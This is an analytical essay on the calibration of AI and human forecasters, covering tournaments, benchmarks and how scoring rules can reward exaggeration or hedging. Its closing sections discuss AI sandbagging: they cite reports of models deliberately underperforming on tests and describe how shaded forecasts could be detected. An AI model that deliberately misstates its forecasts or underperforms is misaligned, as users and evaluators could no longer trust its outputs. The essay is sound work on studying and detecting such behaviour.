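Models can also forecast too high without any such reward, as in the study by Bosse and colleagues. They may have learned to do this from human writing, or they may overestimate change for some other reason.

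The bias also makes human forecasters easier to beat. Hoga and Lehmann calculate that miscalibration adds about 0.011 to the average Brier score on deadline questions, compared with 0.002 on fixed-date ones. An AI that corrected for the difference could therefore beat these forecasters by nearly 0.009 on deadline questions without knowing anything more about the events. This figure is for individual forecasters, so the advantage over a crowd's combined forecast could differ.

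A trainer who uses human forecasts as targets could try to remove the bias first. Hoga and Lehmann's fitted line would lower a deadline forecast of 25% to about 19%, but it would turn a forecast of 4% into a number slightly below zero, so it can't correct the very low forecasts that are common in the last weeks before a deadline. Correcting those would take a separate curve fitted to low forecasts, with the forecasts grouped by the number of days left.

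## What live tournaments and benchmarks show about AI forecasters

Correcting for the human bias on deadline questions matters more than it did two years ago, because the best AI forecasters have nearly caught up with the best people. In Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments, AI forecasters called bots answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Both of these long-running contests measure the average accuracy of AI forecasts. There is much less evidence about calibration in the last days before a deadline, and most of it is indirect.

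### The professionals' lead in FutureEval

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The points are 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores, so a gap this size is like the bots giving 49.9% to an outcome that the professionals give 50%. The gap could easily be chance (p = 0.935), but that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a true lead of six points for either side would also fit the data.

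The table gives the bot team's score in each comparison so far. The intervals come from Metaculus, except the last, which was calculated from the p-value.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
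| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20 is like giving 41% where the professionals give 50%, so the bots improved a lot between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The further change in summer is too small to distinguish from chance.

Metaculus picks the bot team using questions that the professionals didn't answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. For yes/no questions, the team's forecast is its members' median forecast. Most bots are much weaker than the team. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot.

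Bots also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, but compares these standings to exhibition results and doesn't treat them as proof that bots forecast as well as people.

FutureEval uses spot scores, so each bot's score on a question depends on one forecast, and Metaculus doesn't require bots to update. The spring tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026 and covered events that resolved by the end of May, which limits the horizon to a few months. One deadline question asked whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March. A single forecast can't show whether a bot would have lowered its probability as that date approached. Metaculus also doesn't report results for deadline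 questions separately from fixed-date ones.

The sample is also too small to show much about jumps. Of the 99 questions that both teams answered in spring, 63 were yes/no. The bots averaged −2.51 on those and 3.47 on 21 numeric questions. If the professionals give an event a 1% chance and the bots give it 4%, the bots lose by 3 points when it doesn't happen and win by 139 when it does. One such surprise would raise the bots' average over the 63 questions by 2.2 points, nearly erasing their deficit.

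The professionals did better on 64% of the shared questions in spring, but the bots often won by larger margins when they did better. The bots would show this pattern if they were slightly more cautious than the professionals, or if they occasionally found evidence the professionals had missed.

### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

Half of ForecastBench's questions are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI,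 and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Nine months earlier, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found superforecasters still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered once (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*). Most AI systems answered other questions later, and the Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment also objects that some market questions need little judgment, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. But the Institute itself lists the old human baseline as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn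 2026.

Early resolution may distort the comparison too. Of the 90 market questions in the human set, 57 had resolved by August 2026. If any of those 57 asked whether something would happen by a date that is still to come, they almost certainly resolved Yes. This favors forecasters who gave them high probabilities, and adjusting for difficulty doesn't fully remove the advantage.

Forecasters give one forecast for each market question and up to eight, for different dates, for each dataset question. For market questions, the prompt includes the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. The difficulty adjustment subtracts the Brier score of the price on the due date, so a forecaster who matched that later price would score zero.

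Dominus applied this rule to 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the due-date price, and none did significantly better after correcting for 527 tests. The due-date price is slightly harder to beat than the older price given in the prompt. Across 3,175 questions, its Brier score was 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the older price.

AI forecasters can score well on these questions largely by relying on the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the price and grades them on the Brier Index, where always forecasting 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. This kind of leaderboard shows whether a system can improve on a recent price, but it includes only one point on each forecast path and doesn't directly show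 how the system handles a jump.

### Are AI forecasters overconfident on average?

A forecaster can be overconfident across all questions, only when it gives probabilities close to 0% or 100%, or only shortly before a deadline. Evidence of one of these patterns doesn't show the others.

The strongest evidence for overconfidence across all questions comes from models without access to news. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 gave its preferred answer an average probability of 73.8% and was right 69.3% of the time. The other four models averaged between 74% and 82% and were right between 64% and 67% of the time. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so Claude's 4.5-point gap could be due to chance, but the other four models were almost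 certainly overconfident.

Nel's headline calibration errors are less reliable. The prompt asked for the probability of Yes, but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% on only one of 300 questions. It gave 90% or more on 104 questions, and only 34% of those resolved Yes. Yet its stated answers to those questions were wrong only 28% of the time, so many of them must have been No. GPT-5.2 was evidently reporting confidence in its answer, and Nel scored the number as the probability of Yes. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the same mismatch, with 31% resolving Yes and only 15% of answers wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error of 0.395, the worst of the five models, is therefore mostly a scoring mistake. That error was also Nel's main evidence that extended reasoning harms calibration.

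The problem mostly disappears when models have news and market prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* gave both to 23 models for 1,367 Kalshi events, which contained 72,136 yes/no markets. The calibration error was 0.042 for GPT-5 and 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 0.069 for the market prices. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.184 and the market's was 0.187, which is well within the margin of error. But 76% of the events were in sports, where people know in advance when the answer will come, so these results are mainly evidence about fixed-date questions.

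Bosse and colleagues found a different error, the bias towards Yes described earlier, on questions that were mostly about policy, business and world affairs. A model with this bias may need to move many of its low forecasts even closer to zero, which is the opposite of the usual correction for overconfidence. The models still did better than a constant forecast of 29%, the share of questions that resolved Yes. That forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.206, compared with 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.149 for GPT-5.

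Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions, again without news. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved Yes. Li and colleagues describe the Claude forecasts as hedged, citing the correlation between the models' errors, but the errors would also be correlated if the models made the same confident mistakes. The later questions resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, and three of the four Claude models have listed training cutoffs after that date, so some answers may have been in their training data.

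### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model in Nel's study whose extreme forecasts we can read directly, because its numbers are consistent with a stated chance of Yes. It was overconfident at both ends, at least when it answered from memory. It gave less than 10% on 36 questions, with an average of 5.4%. A calibrated forecaster would expect two of those to resolve Yes, and seven did. It gave 90% or more on 20 questions, with an average of 94.6%, and 14 resolved Yes instead of the expected 19. If the questions are independent, each result has less than a 1% chance of arising by luck.

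The best-calibrated model in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, OpenAI's o3, was almost always right in both of these ranges. The two findings don't conflict, because o3 had access to news and prices and answered different questions.

Ten-point probability ranges are too wide to test forecasts on deadline questions. In the 90-day example with a 30% chance, the correct forecast falls from nearly 10% to 0.4% over the last 26 days. A model that forecast 5% on each of those days would still look well calibrated in the lowest range.

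ForecastBench has many more forecasts at the extremes, because half of its market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. The average entry did worst relative to the market on these questions, and Dominus puts the difference from the most uncertain questions at 0.035 in Brier score. Forecasting closer to 0% or 100% than the price can't produce a loss that large. If a price of 2% is right, lowering it to 0% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0004, while raising it to 20% worsens it by 0.032. The typical entry must therefore have been too close to 50%, or on the wrong side of it, when the price was near 0% or 100%. Many of the 527 entries are old or weak models, so this may not hold for the leaders.

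*LLM-as-a-Prophet* also describes models as more conservative than the market, because they gave probabilities below the market price on markets that resolved Yes. This is weak evidence of excessive caution, because for events that happened, a calibrated forecaster with less information will usually have given lower probabilities than a better-informed one.

The market is also an imperfect reference. Le found that political prices are often too close to 50%, so a model that gives 97% when the price is 92% may be right.

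According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots also correct their forecasts before submitting them and restrict their probabilities to a range between a minimum and a maximum. The right limits depend on the questions. If the honest forecast is 0.4%, as it is on the last day of the 90-day example, a minimum of 1% lowers the expected score by 0.2 points on the FutureEval scale, and a minimum of 5% lowers it by 3.7. A reliability curve for such bots would partly reflect the limits their builders chose.

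Trading profits don't reliably show which forecaster is more accurate. *Prediction Arena* (2026) had models trade with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket and ranked them by account value. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* gives an example in which an overconfident forecaster makes money and a more accurate one loses it. The true chance is 60% and the price is 50 cents. A forecaster who says 90% buys Yes and gains an average of 10 cents a contract. One who says 45% buys No and loses an average of 10 cents, despite having the better expected Brier score (0.2625 against 0.33).

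### The last days before a deadline

The table lists what the main live and market-based sources measured. None of them groups forecasts by the number of days left before a scheduled deadline.

| Source | Sample | Forecasts near 0% and 100% | Results over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | 297 questions, 99 shared with professionals | Not reported | Not split |
| Dominus | 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench market questions | Compared with the market price | Not split |
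| *LLM-as-a-Prophet* | 1,367 events | One ten-point range at each end | By hours before resolution |
| Nel | 300 questions | One ten-point range at each end | Not split |
| Li and colleagues | 3,000 questions | Not reported separately | Before and after a training cutoff |

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, each model forecast an event several times, with each new forecast made halfway between the previous one and the event's close. Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market long before resolution, but the market overtook them as resolution approached. The main results exclude forecasts from the final three hours, on the grounds that these mostly test access to breaking news.

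These results group forecasts by time before the actual resolution, which makes even a perfect forecaster look biased on deadline questions. Basketball games end close to their scheduled times, so the distortion is probably small for most of this sample. The ranking of models and market is also sound at each point, since both forecast the same events at the same times. But a worse Brier score could mean that the models' probabilities were too high, too low or too extreme. GPT-4o collected the search results that all the models read, so one slow search could have made all their forecasts worse.

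The Kalshi test by Lee and colleagues, in which models also fell behind the market near the close, has the same limits. Web search helped most then, so missing news is a likely cause in both studies. A model without news of a signed ceasefire may still give a 10% probability, and that forecast could be well calibrated given the information it had.

The signs of overconfidence in FutureSim came from free-form questions, and Goel and colleagues didn't break the forecasts down by days left. De Neufville, who has watched AI forecasters at work, says they are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, but this is a practitioner's impression and isn't specifically about deadlines.

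Metaculus tells its own bots that the criteria "have not yet been satisfied", and has them begin by writing down how much time is left and give extra weight to the status quo. These instructions should help as a deadline approaches, but Metaculus hasn't published a comparison with bots that lack them, so we don't know how much they lower the forecasts. Metaculus' Market Pulse tournaments do require bots to keep updating their forecasts, but they use groups of numeric questions.

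Forecasters usually overestimate the chance that something will happen by a deadline, but they may underestimate it when the question is about AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. A single miss is weak evidence, but Alexander adds that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. If so, a correction that lowers every deadline forecast would make forecasts about AI less accurate. However, a list of famous misses leaves out the low forecasts that turned out well, and many of the misses share a single cause, so there are far fewer independent tests than misses.

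## Incentives to exaggerate, hedge or sandbag, and whether models respond

Tournament records show how accurate forecasts were, but not whether the forecasters believed them. Sempere and Lawsen quote a user in the top 1% of the platform CSET-Foretell on whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The user expected a lot of points for a Yes, but a No would take years to resolve, and the user said, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". Impatience is one motive for reporting a probability one doesn't believe, and badly averaged scores create another. Prizes, fear of a bad score and influence over the event can also give forecasters a reason to misreport.

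### Prizes for finishing first

A proper score rewards honesty if forecasters want the best average score, but many contests only reward the top few. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with one question and two forecasters. The first believes the event has an 80% chance, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so expects a 20% chance of winning. By reporting 91% instead, the first would win whenever the event happens, which raises that expected chance to 80% and worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.012.

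In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler analyzed contests in which forecasters care about both their score and a bonus for beating their rival. According to Witkowski and colleagues' summary of the result, forecasters who care about rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Late in a question with a deadline, that usually means reporting a lower probability. If a rival reports 4%, a forecaster who believes 5% can expect to win 95% of the time by reporting 3%.

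In a large forecasting contest, some forecasters do better by betting on the unlikely outcome, because they will have few rivals if it happens. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) finds that when enough forecasters with the same beliefs compete for one prize, they report only 0% or 100%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each picks an outcome at random, with a probability close to that outcome's true probability. If an event has a 4% chance, about 4% of a very large field would report 100% and everyone else 0%. An outsider would learn almost nothing from the winner's forecast, though the average forecast would still be close to 4%.

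Sempere and Lawsen ran 10,000 simulations of a smaller contest with 35 forecasters and ten yes/no questions. The table ranks four groups by how often they finished in the top five.

| Rank | Group | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 skilled forecasters | Change the forecast nearest 50% to 0% or 100% at random |
| 2 | 10 unskilled forecasters | Report their own estimates, which have large errors |
| 3 | 10 skilled forecasters | Push their forecasts slightly towards 0% or 100% |
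| 4 | 10 skilled forecasters | Report their own estimates, which have small errors |

The honest, skilled group came last. On a question with a 50% chance, an honest forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, while a forecast of 0% or 100% gets 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Gambling on that one question therefore improves the forecaster's average over the ten questions by 0.025 or worsens it by 0.075. This makes the expected score worse, but the gamble can still be the winning strategy because just missing the top five is no better than coming last.

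Asking more questions weakens the incentive to distort forecasts. In simulations with numeric questions, the gain from distorting a single forecast mostly disappeared once there were about ten questions. In a five-question contest against 30 others, a perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest and 17.3% of the time after altering the spread of two forecasts.

Some people do choose their forecasts to improve their chances of winning. Witkowski and colleagues report that the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results told the organizers he had modeled his competitors' likely entries and searched for the submission most likely to win a prize. Paleka and colleagues quote a similar admission from the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest.

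Someone who is already ahead has the opposite incentive. In *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), the author describes leading a tournament with a few games left and switching to much more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. The cautious probabilities turned out to match the bookmakers' odds almost exactly. He concludes that everyone should submit all their forecasts in advance. On deadline questions, this would stop forecasters from using new information, but on the opening day they could still submit a curve that allows for the passage of time.

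The same distortion can appear even if an AI system doesn't want a prize, because developers tend to keep the versions that top a leaderboard, and those may just have made lucky bets. Paleka and colleagues think it is unclear whether current models bet consistently on causes shared by several questions, because their forecasts on related questions aren't very consistent. Training can also create a contest if the trainer reinforces only the best-scoring rollout in each group. When an event's true chance is 4%, the lowest forecast in the group scores best 96% of the time.

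### Paying in chances to win

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Their remedy is a lottery called ELF, in which better scores bring a better chance of the prize. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is one minus the Brier score. Forecasters can't change the others' scores, so they get the best chance of winning by maximizing their own expected score. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster now has a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and 48.5% with a report of 100%.

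Subtracting the other scores is important. An older family of mechanisms by Lambert and colleagues can multiply a forecaster's score by a number that depends on what the others report. Witkowski and colleagues work through a case with one expert, who believes 80%, and three less accurate rivals. The rivals' reports tend to be higher when the event is going to happen, so the expert's score counts for more after a Yes (a weight of 0.6) than after a No (0.448). The best report is then

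0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.448) = 84.3%

This is the same fault as in any score whose weight depends on the outcome. ELF avoids it.

To keep forecasters honest, ELF leaves most of the result to luck. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a field of 100, even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

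However, that can take tens of thousands of questions. Suppose one forecaster says 30%, another says 20% and the true chance is 30%, so their expected Brier scores differ by 0.01. The better forecaster wins each lottery 50.5% of the time, and their lead reaches two standard errors after about 40,000 questions. Comparing the Brier scores directly takes about 340 questions. I-ELF is also guaranteed to reward honesty only if forecasters treat the questions as unrelated, which they wouldn't if many concerned the same war. And neither version can use the log score, because log scores have no lower limit.

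Sempere and Lawsen also recommend lotteries, but note that some forecasters may care more about being known as the best than about winning the prize. These forecasters will still exaggerate to top the ranking, so Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous. They also warn that people have little reason to work on their forecasts if better ones barely raise their chance of winning.

Exaggeration may also do some good. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. But whoever combines the forecasts can instead collect honest ones and extremize their average, choosing by how much.

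### Hedging against a bad score

Forecasters who dislike large losses have a reason to move towards 50%. Suppose a platform pays 100 × (1 − Brier score) dollars for a forecast, so that a perfect forecast earns $100 and a certain but wrong one earns nothing. Someone who values every dollar equally should report honestly. Now take a forecaster for whom the value of money rises with its square root, so that $100 is only twice as good as $25. If this forecaster believes p, the best report q maximizes

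p√(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p)√(1 − q²)

| Belief | Best report |
|---|---|
| 4% | 9% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 83% |

Most forecasts on deadline questions are below 50%, so hedging towards 50% would raise them and could look like a bias towards Yes. Hoga and Lehmann mention risk aversion as another reason for dishonest forecasts, but it is a poor explanation for the gap they found between deadline and fixed-date questions, because it should affect both types. It should also lower forecasts above 50%, where the deadline forecasts were too high by the largest margin.

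Paying in lottery tickets also removes this incentive. If a Brier score of 0.09 earns a 91% chance of a fixed $100 prize, the forecaster gets either $100 or nothing, so their best strategy is to maximize their chance of winning, however much they dislike risk.

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes the average reward, so it doesn't produce this kind of hedging. But a trainer can introduce it by transforming the score on each question. Using √(1 − Brier score) as the reward would train a model to give the hedged forecasts in the table. Using the square root of the Brier score as the penalty has the opposite effect, because the penalty becomes the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. A model that estimates a 4% chance then does best by answering 0%.

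### Copying the crowd and skipping questions

Peer scores reward people for copying the crowd on questions they know nothing about, although they don't change the best report on a question someone has decided to answer. Sempere and Lawsen prove that reporting the average forecast always scores at least as well as the average forecaster. Suppose one person says 2%, another says 10%, and a third copies their average of 6%. If the event doesn't happen, the copier's Brier score is 0.0036, compared with an average of 0.0052 for the other two. If it does happen, the scores are 0.8836 and 0.8852, so the copier does better by 0.0016 either way.

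For someone with no information, 6% may be an honest forecast, so this isn't necessarily misreporting. One of the two authors, then a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought in 2021 that someone could reach its top 100 within a few months by doing only this. An AI agent could do it on every question with almost no effort. It is similarly unclear whether the FutureSim agents that drifted towards their group's forecast were misreporting.

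A platform that ranks people by average Brier score also gives them a reason to skip uncertain questions. Someone with an average of 0.09 should expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. On the 90-day question that opens at 30%, they would protect their average by waiting 64 days and forecasting only for the last 26. The platform would then lose the early forecasts, which are the most useful for planning ahead. Requiring a forecast on every question from the day it opens fixes this, and the rule is easier to impose on an AI system than on a volunteer.

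### Forecasts that change the event

Proper scoring rules are guaranteed to reward honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A widely read forecast that a bank will fail before 1 July might frighten its depositors. Suppose the chance of failure is 20% plus half of whatever probability the forecaster publishes. The only honest forecast is then 40%, which makes the chance of failure 40% and gives an expected Brier score of 0.24. Publishing 0% gives the best expected score, 0.20, even though the forecaster believes the bank would still have a 20% chance of failing.

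The distortion is smaller when a warning makes the event less likely. If regulators act on warnings, for example, the chance of failure might be 60% minus half the published probability. The honest forecast is again 40%, but the forecast with the best expected score is 42.5%.

In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study this problem in general. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after publishing it, as 40% does here. They prove that the forecast with the best expected score usually isn't a fixed point. For yes/no questions, scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point if the forecaster's influence is limited. This is impossible with three or more possible outcomes.

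Training on questions that have already resolved avoids this incentive, because a new forecast can't change a past event. The incentive could appear if a company rewarded a model for live forecasts that investors or officials read.

### Three explanations for a wrong forecast

A model whose forecasts are consistently wrong in some situation may have misjudged the evidence. It may have learned in training to state numbers that leave out some of the information it could have used, for instance by always staying near 50%. Or it may be sandbagging, which means giving a worse forecast on purpose. Only sandbagging involves anything like a motive, and the three causes call for different remedies.

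The distinction only makes sense if a model's "belief" means something other than the number it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's decisions to identify its belief. If a model acts as though a disease is likely while stating a low probability, the stated number poorly reflects whatever drives its behavior. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

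| Explanation | When the stated consequences of a good forecast change | When the model bets or makes a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Honest miscalibration | Forecast stays the same | Choices fit the stated probability |
| Habit learned in training | Forecast stays the same | Choices may reveal more than the stated probability |
| Sandbagging | Forecast gets worse when doing well has a cost | Choices may reveal more, unless the model also distorts them |

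### Telling models how they will be scored

Yamin and colleagues gave four models patient descriptions and asked for the probability of a diagnosis. In one version of the prompt, they told the model that they would score its answer by squared error. Each model judged 200 cases five times in each of four medical tasks.

| Model | Standard deviation across repeated answers | Typical difference between the two prompts |
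|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 |

Two independent answers to the same prompt would typically differ by about 1.4 standard deviations. The changes in GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers were within this noise, so the announcement had no visible effect on them. Llama's answers changed by more than noise can explain, but the table doesn't show whether they improved.

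These results are consistent with both an honest forecaster and one that ignores scoring rules, since squared error rewards honesty and gives neither a reason to change its answer. To tell them apart, researchers need to announce a rule that rewards exaggeration. If a model is told that its penalty will be the absolute difference between its forecast and the outcome, and its forecast moves from 10% to 0%, it is responding to the incentive. Yamin and colleagues wrote a prompt with that rule, but their comparison of prompts covers only squared error.

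*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which models estimate how likely a report is to be true. When the prompt announced a quadratic score but the game never revealed whether reports were true, the smaller of the OpenAI models answered exactly 50% in all twelve rounds, while other models responded differently. This could be a hedge, since 50% guarantees a Brier score of 0.25. But a forecaster who starts at 50% and never learns any answers has little reason to move, so 50% may also have been the model's honest estimate.

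Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow a stated rule about when to answer. Under the rule, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and abstaining t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. This matters for probability scores because any proper score is equivalent to a weighted mixture of such threshold decisions.

In Moon's tests of 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions, abstention depended much more on the prompt's wording than on the stakes, which were set by t. With t at 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

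The models did little better when Moon's prompt gave them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with t. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring t and 1 means following the rule exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising t barely changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

The largest models may respond more. Moon cites a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold t rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than if they had always abstained. After Moon trained one small model on four thresholds, the model answered less often as t rose, including at thresholds it hadn't seen. But when "Keep your reply to a few words" was added, it went back to answering 93% of the questions.

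For forecasting, this suggests that writing a scoring rule into the prompt is a weak way to get honest probabilities from small models, and that these models are unlikely to game a bad rule just because the prompt mentions it. Neither conclusion applies to a rule used in training, because training changes the model directly.

### Bets, decisions and internal signals

If a model states one probability and acts on another, its choices might reveal the difference. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models predicted whether other models would answer math and logic questions correctly, with and without betting play money on their predictions. Accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But about 99% of predictions with bets of at least 40,000 coins were right, while those with tiny bets were much less reliable. The pilot didn't also ask models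 for probabilities, so it doesn't show that bets reveal anything stated probabilities would not.

Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation about the same patient, asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contains everything the model uses, knowing its decision shouldn't help predict the true diagnosis. The decision added information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Including it reduced the squared prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the others. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the margin of error on that reduction included zero.

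Risk aversion can't explain the result, because a cautious decision-maker's choices would still depend only on its belief. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove it either. But noise is a simpler explanation than concealment. A model's answers vary when researchers repeat the question, so a decision from a second conversation is partly a second reading of the same noisy estimate, and two readings predict better than one. A useful control would replace the decision with a second stated probability. If that improved predictions just as much, there would be no evidence that the model's decisions use anything its forecasts leave out.

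Researchers can also read probabilities directly from open models. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave each option, rather than the option it chose. Moon then calibrated these probabilities and used them to decide which answers to keep at a threshold of 0.5. This kept 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right. When the models could reply "I abstain" and decided for themselves, they answered only 7% of the questions. So the networks contained usable information about their accuracy that their decisions didn't reflect. But the calibration didn't always carry over to other questions. At a threshold of 0.75, probabilities calibrated on one set of trivia questions did worse on another set than always abstaining.

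None of these experiments tested forecasts of events in the news. They make it plausible that a model's stated forecast omits some information the model could use, but the evidence so far suggests that noise and poor use of confidence are more likely explanations than a separate probability the model doesn't state.

### Underperforming on purpose

Some models have deliberately done badly on tests when the test materials gave them a reason to. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) that several models answered arithmetic questions less accurately after reading that a high score would have unwelcome consequences for them. The models gave answers rather than probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would deliberately misstate a probability in a forecast.

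A deliberately skewed forecast would be harder to notice than a wrong answer to a multiplication problem, because a forecast of 5% instead of 10% looks reasonable whether or not the event happens. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated model, because the model could make its decisions match its false probabilities.

An experiment on forecasts could give a model the same questions and news under two prompts, one of which attaches a penalty to forecasting well. A third prompt of similar length should mention a consequence that doesn't depend on accuracy, to check whether the extra text alone changes the answers. If repeated answers vary as much as GPT-5's did with high reasoning, about 26 answers under each prompt would be enough for a shift from 10% to 5% to reach two standard errors. Researchers could see a difference before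 any question resolves, but they would need outcomes to tell which set of forecasts was worse.

### How many outcomes would reveal a shift from 10% to 5%

If a model shades its forecasts under every prompt, comparing prompts can't detect it, so researchers have to check the forecasts against outcomes. A single jump provides very little evidence of shading. Suppose a model forecasts a 5% chance of an event, and the event happens. That occurs one time in 20 if 5% was right and one time in ten if the right forecast was 10%, so the jump only doubles the odds that the forecast was too low. Someone who previously put the chance of shading at 5% should raise it to about 10%.

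If a forecaster says 5% on each of 144 independent questions and the true rate is 10%, the gap reaches two standard errors. With 200 such questions, we expect 10 events if the forecasts are right and 20 if the true rate is 10%. If we treat 16 or more events as a sign of shading, we will wrongly flag an honest forecaster 4.4% of the time and detect the shift 86% of the time.

Those numbers assume that the model shades every forecast. If it shades only one in ten, the overall rate of Yes rises from 5% to 5.5%, and detecting that takes more than 8,000 questions. Misreporting on only a few important questions would be nearly impossible to detect from a model's calibration record, unless researchers guessed which questions those were and tested them separately.

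Even a clear result from 200 questions shows only that the forecasts were too low. To argue that the model could have done better, researchers would need to elicit better forecasts from it by changing the stated consequences, looking at its bets or briefly training it on other resolved questions. If a little training on unrelated topics moved its forecasts from 5% to 10% and also improved its ranking of which events were more likely, the model probably had the information already. If every forecast simply doubled, the training may only have corrected an honest bias.
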